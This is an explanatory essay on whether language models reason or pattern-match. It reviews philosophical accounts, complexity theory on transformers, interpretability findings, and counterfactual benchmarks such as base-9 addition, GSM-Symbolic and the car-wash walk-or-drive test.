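A system that relies on content-specific steps needs separate machinery for every input it might meet, as a lookup table needs a line for each. If the right response depends on a sequence of earlier events, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A content-general procedure avoids the need for separate machinery, though it usually takes more computation to run. Shea thinks human concepts take part in both kinds of step, and that a system benefits from having both.

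He also says networks can learn steps that apply whatever the content, without anyone building them in. In one study he cites, a network with a separate memory store learned to identify who played a given role in a story, even when the answer went against the correlations in its training data.

On this account, the imaginary model's success with "cat" and failure with "borp" is good evidence that it handled the cat question by a content-specific route, because a content-general procedure for modus ponens would treat both words the same way. This is not proof, since the model may have a general procedure that fails here for another reason. For instance, the software may split an unfamiliar word into several tokens, which the model then does not track correctly.

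As a definition of reasoning, though, the distinction is too broad. A pocket calculator adds any two numbers by the same procedure, and few people would say that it reasons. Even the photograph-labelling network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whatever the photograph shows. Shea avoids this last problem by applying the distinction only to the patterns of activity that represent things like trains and cherries, not to the arithmetic underneath. He was describing kinds of computation and did not claim that every content-general step is reasoning. Millière and Buckner bring his distinction into the dispute about language models, where it works better as a requirement for reasoning than as a full definition.

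### Buckner's lower bound

Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote that survey, looked for the minimum that could count as rational inference. His *Rational Inference* (2019) opposes the old view that creatures without language cannot make rational inferences, because a large body of research shows flexible behaviour in animals and infants. The University of Houston's *Do animals think rationally?* (2017) describes one case, in which lions in the Selous Game Reserve reportedly learned that giraffes are suitable prey in a sandy river bed, where they can get stuck and trip.

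On the kind of account Buckner defends, a lion can judge that the present situation is similar to ones in which a hunt would succeed, using a rich representation of the scene and rules of thumb that work in its surroundings. The lion has no sentence "if the giraffe is on sand, it will trip" to apply modus ponens to. Such an inference is rational in a practical sense, but it still has to be flexible. Boghossian discusses the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's contrast between a frog that keeps swallowing lead pellets as if they were flies and a piping plover, which normally fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith says the plover reasons. Boghossian disagrees because he doubts that the bird could have chosen to do otherwise.

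Millière and Buckner apply the lower bound to language models. A model would reason in this minimal sense if its internal steps followed general procedures that respond to the structure of a problem, and did more than activate memorised input-output pairs. The imaginary model might meet this standard if it can also handle ferrets and kettles, which it has never seen in such a question. Its answer about the cat can then count as a modest inference, and the borp only marks the limit of its ability. The model doesn't meet the standard if it has only stored the answer about cats and whiskers.

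Judging by similarity is also what many sceptics mean by pattern matching. If the lower bound is right, a model could reason and match patterns at once, so evidence that it relies on similarity would not show that it doesn't reason. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), a blog post defending an account of this kind, accepts that there is no sharp line and describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in language. A continuum fits the animal evidence better than a strict division would, but the question then becomes how far along it a particular step in the model lies, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that.

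### Judging by results

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, asks what language contributes to intelligence, which he can study without knowing whether a model has a mind. He says a system succeeds at domain-general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the areas in which people reason, such as causes, other people's aims, logic and number, and does so in a way that goes beyond "pure memorization or its near equivalent". By inference he means only producing conclusions, "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out". He replies that critics who say models lack the right mental states are using the word in a different sense.

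For example, he asked ChatGPT in 2024 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. He contrasts this with an imaginary program that writes fluent English but makes no sense. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, the imaginary program replies that birds build nests in many states. Both programs write grammatical English, so the difference between them must be in the quality of their inferences.

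By this standard, language models reason, and so does the imaginary model if it does well enough in other areas, because failing on invented words is a weakness in one area. Rothschild acknowledged that the models he knew had notable weaknesses in logic and mathematics but still counted them as powerful general reasoners.

Block's lookup machine shows the purpose of the second condition. If the machine had a perfect stored reply to every question in every area, including the one about the borp, it would meet the first condition better than any person could, but it would fail the second because it would have memorised everything. The second condition concerns how the machine produces its answers, so Rothschild's account is not purely about results. On a purely results-based account, the lookup machine would count as reasoning.

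Nobody could build such a machine, so it gives no reason to distrust results in practice. But Rothschild still has to explain the phrase "near equivalent". He says that even a model that repeats a passage from its training data has usually solved a difficult inference problem in choosing which passage to repeat. His only exception is when the question and answer occur in the training data as a single sequence. On that reading, the network that Chang and colleagues trained on random tables was reasoning when it answered thousands of new questions, even though it could answer them only by swapping fragments.

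### What would change the verdicts

Suppose developers train the imaginary model further, until it also answers correctly about borps and other invented words it has never seen. Boghossian would still say that it does not reason. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have stronger grounds to suspect a built-in rule, but would still need to know whether the model's internal states have the right structure. Rothschild could already have counted the model as a reasoner before this training.

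The improvement matters most on Shea's distinction, because it is evidence that the model has switched from a content-specific step to a content-general one. Two researchers could therefore agree on every answer the model gave before and after the extra training but disagree about whether anything important had changed.

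## What training and inner workings show

Whether a language model can reason depends on what its training produced, and researchers can partly find that out by looking inside the trained network. Some people argue from the training method alone that models cannot reason, because training teaches them only to predict the next token and so that is all they can do.

### The argument from training

Højer offers a careful version. He takes reasoning to mean thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues in three steps:

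1. A language model is a *Markov kernel*, a function that assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. The input is the text so far, up to some maximum length, and the outputs are the possible next tokens.
2. Training adjusts this function to fit the training data. It does not require the function to respect logic.
3. When a model's output looks logical, it therefore reflects regularities in the data. These may hold for most inputs, but nothing guarantees that they hold for all.

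He concludes that the models are statistical pattern matchers whose output sometimes resembles reasoning. As support, he cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models violated logical consistency.

The first step is true but gives little support to the conclusion. Any program that takes a limited input and outputs probabilities is a Markov kernel. A program that applies logic perfectly to arguments of up to 10,000 symbols, giving "valid" a probability of either 1 or 0, is therefore a Markov kernel too.

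The second step is true of pretraining. It is less accurate for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and valid reasoning usually produces more of them. Still, DeepSeek's training recipe did not grade the intermediate steps, so it did not directly require them to be valid either.

The third step is the weakest. Suppose the training data contain many correct sums. A network that had learned to add would fit those data very well, and its correct answers would both reflect a regularity in the data and come from a general procedure. A model could learn the procedure because of the regularity, but Højer treats the two as alternatives.

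### Measuring approximate logic

Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. Write κ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to output y after text x. Let T be a set of changes that leave the logic of a text alone, such as renaming Tom the cat. The model is approximately invariant under T if, for every change t in T,

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε_T

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%, and renaming the cat changes these to 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.15. A model that ignored irrelevant changes would have an ε_T of 0.

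The other measure concerns a rule of logic r, such as modus ponens. Whenever y follows from x by that rule, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r

If "yes" is correct in both versions of the cat question, the model's lowest probability for a correct answer is 80%, so δ_r is at least 0.2.

Researchers would need both numbers, because a model that answers "yes" to everything has an ε_T of 0, and only δ_r shows that it gets questions wrong. The definition of δ_r works only for questions with a single right answer, because two different conclusions cannot both have a probability near 1.

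Højer has not yet measured any models this way. He plans to train small transformers on artificial data with a known logical structure and see how the scores change. But he says the measures would show only how stable a model's predictions are, so a score of 0 on both would apparently not be enough to change his mind about whether the model reasons.

Højer suggests replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which he thinks has fewer psychological connotations. In statistics, "inference" means generalising from a sample, and in machine learning it usually just means prediction. The word may have fewer psychological connotations among statisticians, but Boghossian and other philosophers use it for the process Højer wants to avoid attributing to the models, so it would need as much explanation as "reasoning".

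### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner reply to arguments of this kind. They call it the "redescription fallacy" to claim that, because developers pretrain language models to predict tokens, the models do nothing else and therefore cannot reason. They argue that people who claim this ignore the later training, which optimises models for other things, and mistake the goal of the training for a complete description of what the trained system does.

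Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but "leaving offspring" is a poor description of how an eye focuses light. Similarly, "predicting the next token" describes the purpose of the network's calculations but not the calculations themselves.

Højer comes close to the fallacy when he says that even a more powerful model is still optimising for the most likely next token. He can avoid it by adding the premise that a system reasons only if its design or training guarantees that it follows logic. His conclusion then follows, whatever researchers find inside a model. But that premise sets a very demanding standard, which people would probably fail too.

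Millière and Buckner need a different premise, the factual claim that a network trained to predict can end up carrying out a general procedure. One well-understood network that does this would show that it is possible, but not that any particular chatbot does it.

### What a transformer can compute

Some limits follow from a model's design alone, as Millière and Buckner accept. The clearest examples come from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem needs.

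A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer problem gives each layer more to process but does not add layers, so the number of sequential operations stays the same. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys mathematical proofs about this limit. Without a chain of thought, realistic versions of the transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

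Many simple-sounding problems are probably outside that class, such as finding out whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, or keeping track of a machine's state through a long list of instructions. This limit depends on unproved conjectures. As of August 2026, nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

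A chain of thought lets the model write down an intermediate result and run all its layers again. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps for different numbers of written steps. The table gives the results for an input of n tokens, with rough step counts for n = 1,000.

| Written steps grow like | Steps at n = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
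|---|---|---|
| no steps | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | At most slightly more, with no known reasoning problem that benefits |
| n | 1,000 | Track any machine that has a fixed number of states |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Also find paths through networks of one-way links |
| any fixed power of n | varies | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps. To find the symbol the machine is reading, it adds up the recorded movements along the tape to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

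*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) has since proved that there is no point beyond which extra steps stop helping. For any reasonable limit r(n) of at least n steps and any ε above 0, raising the limit to r(n)¹⁺ᵋ lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. For example, they can solve more problems with a limit of n¹·¹ steps than with a limit of n. The proof does not depend on unproved conjectures.

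So a system that produces one token at a time can still carry out long logical procedures by writing tokens and reading them back. Højer accepts that a chain of thought makes a model more powerful, and his argument does not depend on denying it.

However, these theorems are about which networks could exist. They use idealised versions of attention and do not show that training would find the right weights. A model could also use its extra steps to look things up. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting such results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

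### A network that learned to follow variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked how a 12-layer transformer developed a general procedure as they trained it on short programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and line 17 names the variable whose value the model must give. If a program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and line 17 names z, the answer is 8. Finding the answer requires following one to four assignments, and the programs also contain other chains of assignments that are not needed to find it.

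For the first 800 rounds of training, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, roughly the level of guessing. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned the shortcut of giving the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of a program. Much later, accuracy rose sharply again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs the network had not seen, whichever line the answer was on.

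To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the network on two versions of a program that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. They copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other and checked whether the answer switched to the other digit. This showed that particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, passed the digit along the chain from "b = 8" to "q = b" to "z = q". The network reused one head in both the second and the third step.

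The network kept the old shortcut alongside the new, general method. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the network sent the digit straight to the end of the program in an early layer. It used the general method where the shortcut would fail. In programs with four steps, the researchers could trace the signal only partway along the chain.

Millière and Buckner call the learned procedure "a clear case of noncontent-specific computation", which is Shea's name for content-general steps. (Millière worked on both papers.) The procedure supports the factual premise they need because the network learned it from programs and answers alone, without instructions for following a chain. Højer could rightly reply that 99.9% is still not a guarantee, but his case would then rest on the demand for a guarantee, since the network does have a general procedure.

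It is uncertain how general the network's method is. The training and test programs both had chains of at most four steps. With only 12 layers and no chain of thought, the network would presumably fail on a long enough chain, even though the method for following a chain is the same at any length.

### A bag of heuristics

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity representing one square, the network's next move was legal on the altered board. The network had therefore learned to represent the board and used that representation to choose moves.

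Later studies of how the network worked out the position found no single consistent method. The network appeared to use many separate local rules, which the researchers called a "bag of heuristics". These rules sometimes conflict, but added together they usually give the right answer. This resembles a model that combines many small templates, although here the templates help build a usable picture of the board.

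Both networks are very different from a modern chatbot. The one that Wu and colleagues trained has 37.8 million parameters, and GPT-3 was already about 4,600 times larger. Since one counterexample of any size is enough, Wu's network disproves the claim that no transformer can learn a general procedure, but it doesn't show whether the largest models use such procedures when they answer ordinary questions. Its shortcut got 44% of the answers wrong, so replacing it could greatly reduce the training error. A shortcut learned from web text might work nearly all the time and never be replaced. For the same reason, Othello-GPT's heuristics are poor evidence that larger models have nothing better.

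### Inside working language models

Researchers have also found mixtures in models trained on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied syllogisms such as "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly", which is valid although its conclusion is false. According to Millière and Buckner, the researchers found evidence of a circuit (a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour) that handles syllogisms the same way regardless of topic. Other parts of the network, which store knowledge of the world, can override this circuit when the logic and the facts conflict.

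A model like this might reject the penguin syllogism even though it has a general procedure for judging syllogisms. Someone who saw only the wrong answer could easily conclude that the model had no such procedure. This may be the kind of interference with a built-in rule that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have in mind, though it is debatable whether another part of the same network counts as a separate system.

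In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity that represented California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only stored a link from Dallas to Austin, there would have been no intermediate step to replace. But they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, working alongside the two-step one.

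The model retrieves a fact in each of the two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Calling the process retrieval is therefore accurate but incomplete, because the model uses the first fact to retrieve the second.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same researchers traced the model's answer to 36 + 59 and found two main pathways. One estimates the total. The other uses only the last digits, and the model has in effect memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combines the two. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

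This can reasonably be called pattern matching, because the last digit comes from something like a stored table and the estimate resembles interpolation. The model does not carry a 1, as children learn to do at school, and it relies partly on an approximate answer to reach the exact one.

But the method can also give exact answers to sums that never appeared in the training data. Two-digit numbers can be paired in 8,100 ways but their last digits in only 100, so the small table is useful for many sums. The method also differs from the substitution that Chang and colleagues define, in which two pieces of an input are interchangeable only if they give the same complete output. This model treats 36 and 46 as alike when it works out the last digit but as different when it estimates the total. The school method also relies on memorised sums such as 6 + 9 = 15, so using a stored fact cannot by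 itself disqualify a method as reasoning.

Both labels fit part of the process, but neither helps much in predicting its mistakes. The mechanism helps more. If the estimate is off by less than 5, combining it with the last digit gives the right total. If the estimate is off by a little more than 5, the answer will be wrong by exactly 10. A model that adds this way should therefore make more errors of 10 than of 1, which anyone can check by giving it enough sums.

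### One direction for reasoning and recall

Those studies each explain one kind of task. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that a single feature of a model's internal activity governs the balance between reasoning and memory.

They studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To sort the questions in one large test, they had GPT-4o score each from 0 (needs memory) to 1 (needs reasoning). They added mathematics problems to the reasoning group and factual questions to the memory group. A model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which they treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. They then subtracted one group's average position from the other's:

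r = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

The result, r, is a direction in that space. The two groups of questions fell on opposite sides along it, in several subjects and languages. In one Llama model, a question's position along r correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

The researchers also added a multiple of r to a model's activity while it was answering, pushing it towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the memory side for memory questions. The Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 49.0% to 53.1%, and a Gemma model's score on the reasoning part of the large test rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Many of the other gains were small, and two of the 24 scores did not change. Still, the results show that the direction affects the answers and is not merely correlated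 with them.

It is less clear what the direction represents. GPT-4o's scores classify questions, and a model can answer from memory even when a question calls for reasoning. A direction that separates mathematics problems from trivia might partly reflect whether a text looks like mathematics. The agreement across languages is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the tests uses GSM8K problems in other languages.

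*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a single direction separated 200 mathematics questions from 200 factual questions of similar length with 99.75% accuracy. But a simple classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 96%. Nabi therefore says that the direction separates these two groups of questions, and does not claim that it causes reasoning.

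He then compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A single direction could still separate the groups almost perfectly, but it was a different direction. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied fairly small models, mostly on questions with short answers, and that they do not know whether the direction matters when a model writes a long chain of thought. Today's leading models are reasoning models that have had extensive reinforcement learning, and Nabi found that the direction had moved after this kind of training. Anyone who wants to use the direction to tell whether one of these models is reasoning or remembering would have to find it again in that model and show that it tracks how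 the model answers rather than what the question is about.

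## Tests that change familiar problems

Researchers can also test, without examining a model's internals, whether it uses a general method. They take a problem that models usually solve and change it so that the general method still works but a remembered answer doesn't. The model's score should stay about the same if it uses the general method and fall if it relies on memory.

Memory can help a model in two ways. The model may have seen the exact question before, because questions from popular tests are all over the web and often end up in the training data. This is called contamination. Changing the numbers in a question is enough to make a remembered answer wrong. A model may also have learned a method that works only for the usual version of a task. It could then solve thousands of new questions of that kind, so researchers have to change the rules of the task to expose the problem.

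### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied how a network follows variables.) One of the tasks was addition. Ordinary numbers are in base 10, which has ten digits. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10 and means nine. To add 27 and 62 in base 9:

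1. Add the right-hand digits. 7 + 2 is nine, which is written 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carried 1. 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. Write down the carried 1. The answer is 100.

In base 10 the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81. The procedure is the one children learn at school, except that the carry happens at nine instead of ten. A model that ignores the change of base will answer 89, which can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9.

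The researchers gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. The table shows the percentage each model got right without being asked for steps.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

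Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its base-9 score only to 38.6%.

A model might fail because it does not understand what "base 9" means. To check, the researchers asked models for the number after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry but very little adding. GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9, so misunderstanding the base explains little of its drop in accuracy. Claude got only 47.5% right, so its near-zero score on the sums is harder to interpret.

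GPT-4 did much better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so text about them is more common, which suggests that GPT-4 depended on what was common in its training data.

But GPT-4 did not rely on memory alone. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its base-9 score rose to 88.4%. Sixteen two-digit sums contain at most 32 of the 81 possible pairs of base-9 digits, so GPT-4 could not have copied all the single-digit sums it needed from the examples. It must have already had most of a general procedure, or put one together from the examples and what it knew about base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that its score was still below the 99.9% it achieved in base 10 with the same number of examples. They also conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which fits these results better than either explanation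 alone.

GPT-4's scores fell on the other tasks too. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the researchers told it to number list items from 1 instead of Python's usual 0. On logic problems, its score fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Its accuracy in judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped places, and guessing would have scored 50%.

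### New numbers and small kiwis

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), changed the questions but kept the rules. The team took 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of math word problems on which researchers had tested chain-of-thought prompting, and turned each into a template with gaps for the names and numbers. They filled in each one 50 times to make 5,000 new questions. They tested 25 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, and 21 smaller models from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama families.

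Most models did worse on the new questions than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, and o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores slightly, and changing the numbers lowered them more.

The drops were much larger when a question included an extra clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The task is to find how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. On questions like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. Phi-3 mini scored 18.0%, down from 80.7% without the extra clause.

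Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. The kiwi answers look like the mistakes of a template that subtracts whenever a story mentions some of the items separately. But o1-preview got more than three-quarters of these questions right, and an explanation of its mistakes also has to fit its correct answers. People still cite the paper often, as *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) points out, although every model it tested is now obsolete.

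### Were the drops real?

Some of the smaller drops could be luck. A model whose true accuracy is 80% will get 87 or more out of 100 questions right about one time in 20. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the scores on the new questions differed from the score on the 100 originals, but treated the original score as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the originals are a small sample too. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they kept their own assumptions.

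Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the smaller models. They accounted for some questions being harder than others and compared each question with its own variants. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. With 20 tests at the usual threshold of 5%, we would expect about one false alarm, so the effect is probably real for some models. For the other 12, the data are compatible with either no drop or a modest one that 100 original questions are too few to detect.

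They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers on average, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down. After they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The larger numbers also make the agreement between models weaker evidence than it looks, because if the new questions are slightly harder, many models will do worse on them for the same reason.

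To find out why the eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt:

- Phi-2 did as well on the new questions as on the old ones when it wrote a short program and let a computer run it. Its difficulty was probably arithmetic.
- Gemma 2B did as well when the examples began by listing the known quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what.
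- For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

They offer these explanations as hypotheses because they did not look inside the models. They also did not retest the questions that had irrelevant clauses, where the drops were far too large to be due to chance.

### Harder or only less familiar?

A changed task may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, and that base 11 has an extra digit symbol. In another of their tasks, a model has to name a particular note in a well-known melody. If the melody is in an unusual key, the model might first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, and this extra step could lower its score. But the model needs that step only if it has stored the melody in one key, so the extra difficulty may itself be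 a sign of memorisation.

Researchers had the same argument about letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", so "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, found that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of these and similar puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order in the prompt. If the new alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, then "x y l k" should change to "x y l w". The scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply, while people still did well.

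Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar list and counting along it, which models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the shuffled puzzles too. If they are right, the earlier failures show a weakness in counting rather than in seeing the analogy. Their reply undermines the inference from the scores to a lack of analogical reasoning, though the failures still matter to anyone who needs the right answer.

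### What a fall from 90% to 80% shows

Suppose a model gets 90% of a published set of word problems right. Researchers rewrite the problems in an unusual form, and the model gets 80%. The rewritten problems also happen to use larger numbers. If both sets are big enough to rule out luck, there are at least three explanations:

- **Contamination.** The model's real accuracy on problems like these is 80%, and it remembered the answers to some it would otherwise have missed.
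- **Difficulty.** The larger numbers cause more mistakes, and would do so in any form.
- **A narrow method.** The model's method works less well when a problem has an unusual form.

A good control is to write two more sets of problems in the usual form and keep them unpublished until after the test. One has small numbers like the originals, and the other has large numbers like the rewritten problems. Each explanation predicts a different pair of scores:

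| Explanation | New problems, small numbers | New problems, large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 80% | 80% |
| Difficulty | 90% | 80% |
| A narrow method | 90% | 90% |

Real results may fall in between, because more than one explanation can be true.

Even the last row would not show that the model lacks a general method. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who knows how to add still makes mistakes when tired. Similarly, a model may have a general method but fail to use it because a habit interferes, as apparently happens when a model's factual knowledge overrides its circuit for judging syllogisms.

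One way to test for hidden competence is to give the model help that does not contain the answer, such as a few examples or more room to write, and see whether its score recovers. With such help, GPT-4's base-9 score recovered most of the way. If no reasonable help works, it is more plausible that the model lacks the ability, though someone may still find a better prompt. A drop in performance matters either way, because users depend on what the model actually does.

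Memory may account for the 10 percentage points that the model lost, but the model still solved 80% of the rewritten problems. A critic who says that it merely remembers answers has to explain those correct solutions too.

### None of the other answers

Most of these studies used mathematics or puzzles. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) used a method that works for multiple-choice questions on any subject: they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". For example, a question might ask for the capital of Australia and offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". The last option is now correct, but a model has to reject the other three to choose it, because it can't associate "Australia" with "Canberra" and pick the matching option.

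They tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, GPT-4o from 84% to 58%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%. DeepSeek-R1-70B started lower but fell least, from 72% to 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%. The other models were GPT-4 Turbo and ten open-weight models, mostly from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

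Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the new option to score 9%. The researchers suggest that it had learned that "none of the others" is usually wrong, which is a different kind of reliance on patterns from remembering the answers.

To see how much contamination mattered, they repeated the test with 950 unpublished university-entrance questions. Models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on the public questions and 50% on the private ones. If remembered questions were the main cause, models should have lost much less accuracy on the private set. Most of the drop must therefore have come from the change in format or from associations between facts, which a model can learn without seeing the test. In a 2026 summary of the journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, they refer only to partial contamination effects.

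The change may also have made some questions unfair. If a question asks which option best explains something, removing that option makes another one the best available, so "none of the others" is no longer clearly right. The models also had to reply with only the letter of the answer, which may have hurt some more than others. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, could work through the options first, while GPT-4o and Claude had to reject three options without writing anything down. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the smaller drops as a sign of better reasoning. They could have tested this by letting every model write out its working.

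### Right answers for the wrong reason

In February 2026, people on social media shared a simple test for chatbots: should someone who wants a clean car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models said to walk, although the car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of similar trick questions, reports an average accuracy of 40% on those with a hidden physical requirement. It attributes the failures to the models' habit of recommending walking for short distances, which is usually sensible, without applying what they know about car washes.

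Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model that answers "drive" may have accounted for the need to bring the car, or may just favour driving. To tell these apart, they ask a second question in which the car is not needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that had accounted for the need to bring the car should now answer "walk".

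They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, had people check the answers, and tested ten models. In one version of each pair, a hidden requirement rules out the obvious choice, as the car does. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement. They score a model by its *selectivity*:

S = P(cautious choice | requirement present) − P(cautious choice | requirement absent)

The cautious choice is the one that would satisfy the requirement, such as driving. A model that always chooses it gets every question of the first kind right but has a selectivity of 0. The table covers five of the ten models and the people who checked the scenarios.

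| | Cautious choice, requirement present | Cautious choice, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked top on the first kind of question, with a perfect score, but fourth by selectivity. The figures for people are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters mostly agreed.

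Most of the models' mistakes were excessive caution, except in scenarios like the car wash, where something has to be taken along. In those scenarios, the models made the right choice only 73% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 only 47%. Telling four of the models to think step by step barely changed their selectivity. But stating the requirement outright helped the models that had missed it most often, which supports the view that they could use the fact but had failed to recall it.

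Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured walking when they had to answer immediately. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favour driving at every distance. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car only shifted the models' preferences towards driving across the whole range. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but in large part because it had only a slight preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

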